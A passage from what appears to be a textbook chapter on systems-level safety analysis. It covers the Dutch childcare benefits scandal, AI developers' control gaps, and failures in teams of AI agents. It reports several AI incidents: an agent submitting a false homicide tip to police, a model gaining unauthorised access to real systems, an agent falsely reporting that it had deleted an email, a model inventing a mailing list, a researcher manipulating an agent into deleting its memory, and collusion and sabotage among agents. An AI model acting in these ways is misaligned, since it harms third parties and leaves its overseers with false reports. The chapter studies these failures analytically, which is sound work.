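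When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car and left Volvo's automatic brakes on. A camera now monitored the person behind the wheel. If that person looked away from the road for several seconds, a chime sounded and a supervisor received a report.

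## Companies and public bodies as controllers

A test driver's supervisor, who receives a report that the driver has looked away, is a controller too. Managers control the supervisor by setting rules and crew sizes, and regulators control the company by granting or withdrawing permits. In this *hierarchical control structure*, each level sets limits for the level below and relies on reports from it.

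Controllers near the top seldom see the process directly. A nurse can check on a patient in person, but a health minister knows the ward only through reports. The minister's mistakes also affect more patients, because one wrong rule applies to every ward in the country.

### Slow and filtered reports

Delays add up as reports move up an organisation. If each of three levels reports once a quarter, news can wait up to three months at each and reach the minister up to nine months late. By then the problem may have changed, and the minister, like the water tank's controller, would be acting on old information.

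Organisations also lose information as reports move up the hierarchy. Suppose 1,000 families complain to a benefits office about ruinous debts. Case workers settle most complaints themselves and pass one in ten to their managers. The managers pass one in ten of those to a director, who passes one in ten to the minister. The minister sees one letter, which looks like an isolated case. Everyone may have acted sensibly, since no minister can read 1,000 letters, but the minister would have learned far more, in less time, from a count of the complaints.

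People who report on their own work have a reason to make it look better than it is, unlike a faulty thermometer, which may read too high or too low. A minister who knows this can allow for it, but won't know how much to adjust.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2005 the Dutch government paid parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. A benefits office within the tax administration, under the Ministry of Finance, paid the money and reclaimed overpayments. The Ministry of Social Affairs was responsible for the rules. In the House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a committee of inquiry describes how the office treated parents it suspected of fraud:

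1. When the office suspected a childcare agency, it stopped the allowances of all the parents who used it, sometimes without warning and before investigating any of them individually.
2. It then checked their paperwork. If a signature was missing, or a parent had not paid the whole of a required personal contribution, it reclaimed the allowance for the entire year.
3. If it attributed the debt to malice or gross negligence, it refused a repayment plan based on income and demanded the full sum in 24 equal monthly instalments.
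4. If the parent could not pay, it could seize the family's car or force the sale of their home.

Suppose a parent received €12,000 in a year and fell €200 short on the personal contribution. Under the rule the tax office applied, the parent owed the full €12,000, or €500 a month for two years. A rule that tax officials proposed in 2014 would have reduced the debt to €200. Parents with the lowest incomes received the largest allowances, so they faced the largest debts.

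The office also used an ML model to select applications for manual checks. The Dutch data protection authority found the model's use of nationality discriminatory. But the group checks began with suspicion of a childcare agency, so a fairer model would not have spared the parents subjected to them.

To control a process, a company or public body needs a goal, the ability to act on the process, the ability to observe it, and a model of it.

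The government had two goals but tied funding to only one. In 2013 ministers wrote to parliament that officials should distinguish fraud from honest mistakes and act proportionately. That year the benefits office received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recoup the sum every year by reducing incorrect awards. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), a report by a second House of Representatives committee, concludes that such arrangements encouraged officials to look for fraud even where there was none.

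The ability to act was divided among several bodies. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest administrative court, recommended a clause allowing exceptions in extreme cases. The cabinet rejected it, in effect because the office had to apply the rules mechanically. In 2009 the government's lawyer advised the office that it could reclaim just part of an allowance and should judge each case on its merits, though a stricter reading was "arguable". The office chose the stricter reading, defended it successfully in court, and then treated the rulings as a reason it could not change course. Tax officials thought a milder rule needed a new law, but the other ministry was responsible for the law, and its officials did not want to change it.

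Ministers could see little of what happened to families. The regular reports they received covered large totals and performance targets, not hardship. Several senior tax officials later said they had been uneasy, but the committee found very little sign of this in the officials' papers to ministers. Two former junior finance ministers described the barrier between themselves and their officials as a "layer of loam".

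In their model of the parents in these groups, officials assumed that about 80 per cent were in the wrong. The committee found no figures to support this ratio. In their weekly reports, case workers treated it as improbable that a parent had acted in good faith. Between 2012 and 2019 the office attributed malice or gross negligence to some 25,000 to 35,000 people. A later random check found the label unjustified in 94 per cent of cases by present-day criteria. The office therefore seldom had adequate grounds on file, but the figure does not show that 94 per cent of these people were honest, because it includes cases in which the office had failed to record a proper reason.

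### Warnings that changed nothing

The authorities received plenty of warnings:

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Officials told the junior finance minister, Eric Wiebes, that reclaiming whole allowances could cause serious financial problems. | He supported a change, but the other ministry's officials did not, and he let the matter drop. |
| 2015 | Senior tax officials resolved to involve politicians in the "dilemma" of the innocent 20 per cent. | The item stayed on a list of actions for a long time and then disappeared. |
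| March 2017 | The office's technical coordinator advised compensating parents in a case called CAF 11. | The office's managers decided against it, and nobody told Wiebes. |
| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the same parents. | The next junior minister, Menno Snel, took it for an isolated case that officials were resolving. |

Parents could object to a decision, but the office handled objections slowly, and its review was not independent of the person who had made the decision. Until October 2019, the Council of State generally upheld the office's strict rule when parents went to court.

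Accounts differ on what the court knew. *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (NL Times, 2023) reports testimony from the head of the court's judicial division that the tax authority always said it would arrange repayment plans, and that the court was long unaware of the financial ruin. If this is true, the court received false feedback. The committee that heard this testimony still concluded in its 2024 report that the administrative courts had known of the devastating results and ignored them.

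Snel changed his view in June 2019, after journalists from *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws had asked questions and he had realised how weak the original suspicion in CAF 11 was. Investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the childcare agency concerned. The journalists did not depend on reports from the benefits office, which may be why they succeeded where the official channels had not.

The scandal gives premise 3 mixed support. Most of the ministers mistook a general problem for a few unfortunate cases. But some people below them understood it better and either kept quiet or acted against what they knew. The managers who rejected the coordinator's advice in 2017 did not lack information.

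The compensation scheme may also have gone wrong. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that an investigation by the newspaper *NRC* found the Ministry of Finance had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. If so, the government failed to identify the victims correctly after it had already failed to distinguish honest parents from fraudsters.

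### Looking for the next scandal

In *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe (2025) applied STPA to two other Dutch agencies, which administer unemployment and other social insurance. They studied documents and interviewed experts, then traced control from the employee who uses an algorithm through a manager, a director and a board to the ministry.

The public agencies in the study have to serve citizens while also policing them, and to treat people individually while automating as much as possible. Political pressure shifts the balance between these demands over time. Managers who monitor only a few performance indicators are less likely to notice a hazard the indicators leave out. Citizens who do not know that an algorithm contributed to a decision cannot easily contest it. The agencies also exchange data automatically, so one agency's outdated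 record can lead another to a wrong decision.

A new national supervisor for algorithms was supposed to watch for such risks, but at the time of the study it had no formal powers. In control terms, it had a goal and some ability to observe, but could act only by persuading other bodies. Wybe Segeren interned at the authority that houses this supervisor and now works there, so he may have an interest in the claim that it lacked powers, though anyone can check that claim against the law.

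Segeren and his co-authors did not derive the specific safety constraints an engineer would need, partly because the scope was so broad. Two of their three hazards, flawed logic and flawed information in algorithmic systems, are causes inside a component. The childcare case showed that a benefits system can ruin people through a rule that officials apply correctly, and an analyst who starts from flawed algorithms could easily miss that.

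### Bad news in companies

Companies can lose or reject bad news too. Kroll and colleagues describe a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank in which the risk department found that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The department responded to this accurate warning by changing core assumptions in its risk model rather than the process being modelled. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss. The sale set off a run on its deposits, and the bank collapsed. Kroll and colleagues blame the pursuit of short-term profit and a culture that rejected information threatening growth.

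Their AI example is Instagram, which uses an algorithm to keep users engaged. Frances Haugen, a former employee of Instagram's owner, Meta, testified that internal researchers had found significant effects on mental health, particularly among teenage girls, and that the company systematically ignored the findings. If this one witness's account is accurate, more testing would not have helped much, because the people who could change the algorithm were not acting on the results they already had.

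Kroll and colleagues also want companies to make decisions *traceable*, so that an investigator can follow a system's behaviour back to the requirement or decision that produced it. Programming tools automatically record every change to the code, but companies often keep only patchy notes on why they changed a goal. The Dutch committee met the same problem when it could not tell from the document it consulted who had chosen the strict rule in 2009. But Kroll and colleagues warn that a large volume of irrelevant documents can be worse than none, and that companies sometimes produce documents to look compliant.

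The disasters they describe show how such habits can do harm, but not how often, because all the organisations they picked had already failed. They also say that the preconditions of disaster are widespread in the information technology sector. If so, most companies with these habits have not had a disaster, and the habits alone predict little. Comparing the failed organisations with similar ones that avoided disaster would be more informative.

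### An AI developer on paper

The companies that build the most advanced AI models also use them internally to write code. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined who is supposed to govern this use. They described one generic developer, based on the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other public documents, and regulations. Then they checked whether each control loop was complete, whether someone was responsible for each safety task, and whether the controllers coordinated.

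They found about 50 gaps. The documents are fairly detailed about technical controls, such as restrictions on what a model can access, but much vaguer about governance. Four control actions have no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on access
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model
- reporting incidents

The second matters especially because it corresponds to obligations in Californian law, so outsiders should be able to verify who carries it out. Carlucci and colleagues also found a named controller who could temporarily expand a model's deployment before an audit, but nobody named with authority to reduce it. In a crisis, staff might agree that a model should have less access and still lose time working out who can order the change. The Dutch ministries had a similar problem, since the office could start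 reclaiming money by itself but nobody took responsibility for stopping it.

These are gaps in public documents, and the companies may have filled them internally. The developer in the study is a composite, so the gaps cannot be attributed to particular companies. Another team might count a different number of gaps, because analysts have to decide what belongs in the control structure and because Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to help read the sources. They did not rank the gaps, so the total of 50 is weak evidence of how dangerous the arrangement is.

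Even so, these documents alone give a regulator limited feedback. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that developers publish summary figures on how well their controls are working and give the full data to an auditor in confidence. That would improve feedback to the regulator without showing attackers where the controls are weak.

### An error discovered months later

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a killing. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

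Mitchell (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers four kinds of unintended action, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions to reach data. The company judges that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. This seems right for the Philadelphia tip, but only because it ended up as spam. If it had reached detectives, they could have spent weeks on it before Anthropic knew to retract it.

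An earlier incident took even longer to discover. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the model had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The company later searched about 141,000 transcripts of such tests and reported three incidents in July, but the search missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident. Staff found the set in August while preparing transcripts to share with METR, an outside organisation.

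In the January case, the feedback existed for months as a transcript that nobody had examined. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million of them (2 per cent) for Claude to review. The review found no further incidents of similar severity, which is reassuring unless the reviewing model shares blind spots with the models it reviews.

Fortune reports that Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. That repairs a component, which is a sensible response to a model that submits forms it should not, but it does not shorten the time before the company learns of the next mistake.

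### Does blaming the system let everyone off?

A critic may object that if the system caused the harm, nobody is accountable for it. When a decision passes through a case worker, a manager, two ministries and a court, each can blame the others. Kroll and colleagues call this the problem of many hands. This happened in the Netherlands. When parliament asked for a solution, the minister of social affairs, Lodewijk Asscher, referred it to the junior finance minister, while the finance ministry was waiting for Asscher's ministry to change the law.

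Explaining how a system caused harm does not require excusing anyone. The 2020 committee listed divided responsibilities, court rulings and fear of bad publicity among the reasons the injustice lasted so long, but wrote that "these explanations can never be used as an excuse". It also listed moments when particular ministers and officials could have decided differently, which assigns responsibility more precisely than a search for one culprit would.

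The simplest way to assign responsibility within a control structure is to place it on the last person who acted. This is quick, but that person often has little control, as Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone suggests. For example, dismissing a case worker would have left the €25 million target in place.

Another approach is to hold the person at the top responsible, regardless of what they knew. This gives ministers a strong reason to ask questions. But if the penalty is resignation, the organisation may lose what that person had learned. Wiebes took over in 2014 from a junior minister who had resigned over delayed benefit payments. The committee found that ministers barely mentioned the repayment problem to their successors.

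It seems fairer to judge each controller by what they could change and what they knew or could have found out. By this standard, the managers who rejected the coordinator's advice in 2017 are more to blame than a minister who never saw it. The ministers are still responsible for failing to ask how many families were in the same position. Without a duty to ask, the standard would reward officials for staying ignorant. Applying it also requires records of who knew what, which is a practical reason for traceability.

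Kroll and colleagues favour investigating failures without treating individual blame as the main remedy, while making clear in advance who is accountable for each decision. These aims are compatible if investigators try to learn why a decision seemed reasonable and someone else decides on penalties. They conflict when the same testimony is used for both, because people who fear punishment have a reason to say less.

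An organisation can also decide in advance how it will respond to bad news, so that nobody has to win an argument about safety as a deadline approaches. Kroll and colleagues give the example of *error budgets* at large internet companies. If a service must be available 99.9 per cent of the time, it may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once that allowance is used up, engineers can delay new features, and an executive who overrules them must account for the decision afterwards.

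The Dutch benefits office could have had a similar rule, such as one that suspended its accusations of malice or gross negligence if more than 5 per cent of them failed a random check. At the failure rate found later, about 47 files in a sample of 50 would have failed. The rule would have worked only if someone outside the office had set the criteria, because the office was meeting its own standards.

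## Systems of interacting AI agents

Companies are starting to give work to AI agents that pass requests and reports to one another. Each agent runs a language model in a loop. The model plans a step, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser, and reads the result before planning the next. In a team, each agent also reads text that other agents wrote.

It is harder to map who controls what when one agent can have several roles. Suppose one agent writes code, a second tests it and a third releases it. The testing agent is a component, because an engineer can try it out alone on sample programs. It is also a controller, because it can send code back for rewriting, and a source of feedback for the releasing agent, which may have no other evidence that the code works. If the testing agent runs only half the tests but reports that all of them passed, the releasing agent acts on false information.

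An agent's specification is also imprecise, since engineers mostly write it in ordinary language. In OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, the instructions are text files that the agent itself can rewrite, so the agent in use may no longer match the version somebody tested. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) add in *Agents of Chaos* that a language model receives instructions and information as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. An agent can therefore mistake information in any message for an instruction, an error similar to the one Ariane's main computer made with diagnostic data.

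Teams of agents are still uncommon outside programming. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies and found that few had deliberately connected their agents by mid-2026. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments.

### Sorting the failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected records of what agents wrote and did (traces) from seven frameworks for building agent teams. Six experts read 150 traces, and the researchers sorted the failures into 14 types. A language model then labelled 1,642 traces.

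To check the labels, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck. If two labellers agree on a share *p* of cases and would agree on a share *c* by chance, then

kappa = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

For example, if two people agree on 94 per cent of labels and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.44 / 0.5 = 0.88. The experts' kappa among themselves was also 0.88. The model's kappa was 0.77, which would mean 88.5 per cent agreement at the same chance rate.

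About 44 per cent of the failures fell under system design, 32 per cent under misalignment between agents, and 24 per cent under weak checking of the results. The 32 per cent includes failures that arise inside a single agent, although Reid and colleagues cite it as the share due to miscoordination. These are mismatches between an agent's actions and its own stated reasoning, the largest type in the group, with 13.2 per cent of all failures. Without them, misalignment between agents accounts for about 19 per cent.

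The other two groups are just as mixed. An agent that ignores its task is classed as a system design failure, though the model may be at fault. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also points out that an engineer cannot tell from a team's design which of the 14 failure types it is likely to show. The classification is therefore more useful for sorting failures afterwards than for preventing them.

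### The same errors in teams that succeed

A count of errors in failed runs can also mislead, because successful runs may contain the same errors. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, checked this. They had teams of open-weight models debate questions from fields such as medicine and finance, and built a classification from 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer. They then compared failed debates with 500 successful ones:

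| Percentage of debates with | Successful | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning errors | 35 | 35 |
| Errors in using tools or evidence | 39 | 38 |
| Coordination failures | 14 | 53 |
| Consensus failures, such as agreeing too early | 51 | 93 |
| Failure to recover from an error | 37 | 94 |

Individual reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, so they do not explain which teams failed. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover from a mistake. This is less of a problem for the row on coordination. Consensus failures became more common in the second round, when the agents first saw one another's answers, which also points to interaction.

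Increasing a team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but giving the agents access to documents did, cutting the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent on questions that require facts from several sources. The change could be described as better feedback for the team or as a better component, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer either.

*CooperBench* (2026) tested programming agents based on five models and found that letting them communicate did not by itself improve their coordination. The agents left out important information, did not always do what they had promised, and failed to anticipate what their partners were doing.

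### Six agents with real tools

Unlike agents that only debate, agents with tools can do damage as well as be wrong. Shapira and colleagues ran six agents for two weeks with their own email accounts, cloud computers and access to the chat service Discord. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers interacted with them, often trying to make them misbehave. The study looked for weaknesses and did not estimate how common they were.

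In one test a researcher asked an agent called Ash to compare notes on recent projects with another agent, Flux. The conversation went wrong as follows:

1. Flux posted messages in the shared channel, and Discord correctly tagged each one with Flux's user ID.
2. Flux later read its own posts and treated them as messages from a second copy of itself.
3. It described the supposed pair as "the same agent in two session contexts" or copies made from identical files.
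4. It began to post its own source code publicly, to compare with its twin's.
5. Ash read the exchange and described the mistake accurately, but did not intervene.
6. After about six minutes, Flux sorted out the confusion and ended the conversation.

The tag Discord attached was accurate throughout, but Flux misread it. Flux arguably failed as a component, since any sensible specification would require an agent to recognise its own messages. But a test with a single user would be very unlikely to reveal the problem, and an engineer could fix it outside the model, for instance by having the software mark an agent's own posts as "you". Ash had the information Flux needed, but as far as the paper records, nobody had made Ash responsible for correcting other agents.

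An agent can also pass on information that is true in its own situation but not in the recipient's. An agent called Doug sent another agent, Mira, a command that had successfully downloaded research papers on Doug's machine. On Mira's machine the command also produced a file, but it was only 1.9 kilobytes because the website had returned a test meant to block automated visitors. Mira noticed the size, inspected the file and eventually found an address that worked, but an agent that checked only whether a file had arrived would have reported success.

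Some of the agents gave false reports. One agent, Ash, told a researcher that it had deleted a confidential email, but it had only reset its own mail program, and the email was still in the owner's online mailbox. Anyone who relied on Ash's report would have wrongly believed that the secret was no longer there.

Information also got lost between conversations. When a researcher changed their display name to that of Ash's owner, Ash detected that the user ID had not changed and refused to obey. The researcher then opened a private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier exchange, and got Ash to delete the files that held its memory and settings.

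In the clearest case in which no agent failed, a researcher told the agents Ash and Flux that whenever one of them posted a message, the other should respond with its thoughts and a question. The resulting loop lasted at least nine days. The instruction is harmless with a person at the other end, because people eventually stop replying, but two agents can follow it indefinitely. This loop did little damage. It used about 60,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), which would cost $2.40 even at the $40 per million output tokens that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists. A loop in which two agents kept placing orders could cost far more.

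Agents can also strengthen each other's confidence without adding evidence. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the email, but they checked their judgement by asking the Discord account, and a real impostor would have given the same answer. They then treated their agreement as further support, although both had relied on that account.

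### The mailing list that did not exist

Reid and colleagues describe a longer episode in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. o3 then asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and from then on every agent that found the file treated it as proof that the list was real.

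Four agents spent four days searching for a list that people repeatedly told them did not exist. Each agent lost more than eight hours of working time before a person ended the search.

The episode began with a component failure when o3 made something up, and a model that never did so would have prevented it. But the fabrication would have done little harm if Sonnet had reported that it could find no list, or if the file system had shown that the file was empty and who had created it. The team included models from different companies, a common remedy for shared errors, but that did not help here.

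### What to record

Investigators can reconstruct the exchange between Ash and Flux because the researchers kept the chat logs. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations record

- each agent's actions, messages and intermediate results, with the context it had at the time
- a lasting identity for every running copy of an agent, because two copies of one model can act differently
- what each agent inferred from a message, as well as the message itself
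- where each shared file came from.

Reid and colleagues use an invented example of a travel booking to show why agents' inferences matter. A contractor asks a company's chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on the request accurately but does not mention the departure airport or the class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, as travellers usually are, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A log of the messages would contain nothing false, so the error becomes visible only if the log also includes the booking agent's assumption. Reid and colleagues would prevent the error by replacing free text with a form, so that the booking agent stops and asks if the airport field is empty.

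Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a framework for investigating single incidents. They distinguish causes in the system, such as dangerous training data, causes in the context, such as hostile instructions planted in what the agent reads, and cognitive causes, such as misunderstanding a request. They want developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and to give these to investigators on request. An investigator could use the framework to list both the shared chat and the misreading as causes of Flux's behaviour.

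Public incident data cannot yet show how often interaction between agents causes incidents. Ezell and colleagues note that incident reporting relies largely on public information, which leaves out a model's written reasoning and browsing history because these may be sensitive. Makers of closed commercial products do not publish traces, so Cemri and colleagues could not include them in their study.

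Many failures are also never reported. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for agent teams, found that about 75 per cent of failures were silent, meaning that the team returned a plausible but unusable answer with no error message. Suppose that 100 tasks fail, 75 of them silently, and that users report 20 of the 25 obvious failures but only five of the silent ones. Silent failures would then be three-quarters of the failures but only a fifth of the reports. It is plausible but unproven that misunderstandings between agents are silent more often than other faults. If they are, public data will understate how common they are.

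Better records would not settle every case. Reid and colleagues point out that investigators may have an incomplete record, or a complete record in which the decisive step is hard to find. Sometimes there is no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Two investigators with the same complete record could still count such a case differently unless they had agreed on a rule.

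### Do stronger models solve the problem?

Several of these experiments used small or old models, and some of the failures should disappear as models improve. *MASLab* (2025) ran a team of agents on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Depending on the test, between 22 and 57 per cent of the team's failures occurred because the model did not write its output in the required format. A model that follows formats reliably would avoid these failures.

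Reid and colleagues also cite a study of a team in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors, so a better planner would have helped this team.

The best way to test whether a stronger model reduces these failures is to change only the model. Pitre and colleagues did this with the same questions and found that teams based on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model failed more often than teams based on a GPT model. The difference came mainly from teams that drifted from one answer to another. The choice of model made no statistically significant difference to how often teams agreed too early, stuck to a wrong interpretation or ignored a correction. This is limited evidence that a stronger model does not make those three failures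 less common. The experiment could have missed a small effect, and the strongest model in the study was an open-weight one with 120 billion parameters, well below the leading models.

Cemri and colleagues redesigned agent teams without changing the model, and results improved, so the model was not the only thing limiting the teams' performance.

*Agents of Chaos* does not offer a fair comparison between Kimi and Claude, because researchers tested them differently. In one case, though, a researcher asked two agents running on the same model, Doug and Mira on Claude Opus 4.6, to move a file, and only Mira complied. When the two agents later discussed this, Doug warned that the requests looked like an attempt to probe their systems. Mira then adopted the more cautious policy, so the interaction between the agents made the system safer.

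Coordination failures, collusion and sabotage still occur with more recent models, according to experiments on groups of Claude agents reported in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Anthropic says that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, making a clear request and getting a clear result, but have trouble when they must deal with one another as lasting colleagues with their own goals and no boss.

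Large teams of agents can work together without misunderstandings regularly ruining the work, and the most impressive example also comes from Anthropic. In September 2026 the company published the first full computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by dozens of agents using a model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 agents running an early version of the next model reproduced such a proof, in 30 hours according to Anthropic.

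It is hard to tell how much the model contributed to the success, because the number of agents and their tools also changed. The task also suits agent teams unusually well. A proof checker rejects any step that does not follow, so an agent that wrongly reports success gets accurate feedback at once, and agents that build on its work can get the same feedback. In the AI Village, agents disregarded correct information that people gave them, and no program stopped them from continuing. Most office work is closer to the AI Village than to a formal proof in this respect.

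A stronger model can also make up for a poor design. It might notice that a conversation has gone on for nine days without a purpose. It cannot infer the airport from a message that leaves it out, but it might ask for it. Shapira and colleagues warn that more capable agents may even widen the safety gap if basic problems remain, such as difficulty telling instructions from information.

For some tasks, the simplest remedy is to use one agent. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites research in which single agents with the same tools and information often matched or beat teams at a much lower cost. Using one agent removes the handovers in which one agent can misread another, but it also removes the chance that a second agent will catch a mistake.

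## Where component explanations and component methods hold up

If many hazards come from interaction, analysts who study a whole system should find some that a component method misses. Leveson and Thomas report that this has happened in every comparison of their method, STPA, with older ones, but they have a stake in the result. Comparisons by other researchers have had less clear results.

### One product, two methods

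Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both STPA and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to a product that turns written descriptions into images. They held workshops with 15 artists, interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such models, and then analysed three stages:

| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
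| Combining the model with filters in a product | 14 | 16 |
| A film-maker's use of the product | 11 | 9 |

Each method produced 47 entries in total, but the match means little because the researchers did not try to be complete. For example, their FMEA of the third stage covered only three of the film-maker's seven steps.

In the FMEA of the training data, the researchers asked how each of six filtering steps could go wrong. Twelve of the 22 failure modes had clear social or ethical consequences. For example, a filter that removes non-English text might also remove new English words and words that particular social groups use. New words often come from marginalised groups, so the product might be unable to draw what artists from those groups describe. The STPA also revealed this problem, but examining one step at a time was enough to find it.

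Only the STPA revealed problems between teams. The ethics staff might send their filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. The product team might also set limits on the image model without seeing what the output filter had blocked. An FMEA can cover an organisation's procedures as well as a machine's parts, so one that listed "send the requirements" as a step might have caught the delay. The advantage of STPA is that analysts must draw the link between the two teams before continuing.

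The comparison was not blind, so it doesn't settle the question. The same researcher led all six analyses, so ideas from one could easily carry over to the next. Nobody checked whether the predicted problems occurred in a real product.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, by Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, applies both methods to a car's forward collision avoidance system and concludes that they deliver similar results. This counts against the claim that STPA always finds more hazards. But two similar lists of hazards can still differ on one that later proves fatal. A collision avoidance system also has well-defined functions, so it suits FMEA better than a hospital ward or a benefits office would.

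*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours STPA over functional hazard analysis, which starts from what a system is supposed to do and is used to work out what happens if the system doesn't do it. The studies therefore disagree about how much STPA adds, and they compared it with different methods on different systems.

FMEA also produces a ranking, which STPA does not. Analysts score each failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, its likelihood, and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores. A failure with scores of 9, 2 and 4 gets

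9 × 2 × 4 = 72.

A failure with scores of 2, 9 and 4 also gets 72, so a frequent nuisance can rank the same as a rare disaster. For ML, the likelihood score is often a guess. A research scientist interviewed in an earlier study by several of the same researchers said you often can't tell whether a social harm is 10 or 90 per cent likely.

### What practitioners expected

That earlier study, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), collected the first reactions of 30 people at six companies who assess or manage the social and ethical risks of ML. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it for ten.

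The interviewees thought that both methods would bring structure to work that lacked it. They liked that STPA starts from the people affected and what they could lose, and they worried that an FMEA could ignore the setting in which people use a model. But many already knew something like FMEA, while STPA was unfamiliar and seemed to require more cooperation between teams. They wanted evidence that STPA worked before exploring it. One product manager thought that companies might need to "hire an entirely new type of person" to use such methods.

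These impressions are good evidence of what would slow adoption, but not of how well either method works, because the interviewees had not tried them. Edgar Jatho and Joshua Kroll, who argue for STPA in their own papers, co-wrote the study.

In the image-generator study, the two methods took about the same amount of time, so FMEA is not obviously the quicker one. The lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, or 60 to 72 hours for all six, not counting the workshops and interviews. A full analysis of a real product would take longer. Both methods take far more staff time than rerunning an existing test on a new version of a model.

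### Would another analyst find the same hazards?

Rerunning a component test usually gives nearly the same number, whereas a hazard analysis depends more on judgement. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) describes an experiment in which 30 safety practitioners analysed the Tempe crash twice, four weeks apart. They used three methods, including CAST, which is based on the same accident model as STPA but is used to explain past accidents rather than anticipate future ones.

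The researchers made the task easier than a real investigation. For CAST, they supplied a finished control structure with 14 control and feedback links, and a list of 17 factors that had contributed to the crash. Participants had an hour to assign each factor to a link and say what type of failure it was.

The researchers measured agreement with a correlation that is 1 when two analyses match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Let *H* be the number of choices that both analyses contain, *F* and *M* the choices that appear in only the first or only the second, and *C* the possible choices that appear in neither. The correlation is

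(*H* × *C* − *F* × *M*) / √((*H* + *F*)(*H* + *M*)(*C* + *F*)(*C* + *M*)).

As a simplified example, suppose two analysts each assign 17 factors to 14 links, which allows 17 × 14 = 238 possible choices. They agree on nine factors and disagree on eight. Then *H* is 9, *F* and *M* are both 8, and *C* is 213, so the correlation is

(9 × 213 − 8 × 8) / (17 × 221) = 0.49.

This is also the median that the researchers found for different analysts using CAST:

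| Method | Same analyst, four weeks apart (mean) | Different analysts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |

CAST did best on agreement between analysts, but none of the methods did well. On average, only 54 per cent of an analyst's CAST choices matched the same analyst's choices a month later, well below the 80 per cent the researchers considered acceptable. CAST users agreed with one another as much as with themselves, probably because the second column covers only ten experienced participants, after a second round of training. Real investigators would probably agree less, because they also have to draw the control structure and find the factors.

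STPA has not done much better. In a similar test against two other system methods, its users identified the most risks, but its scores for consistency and agreement with experts were only weak to moderate.

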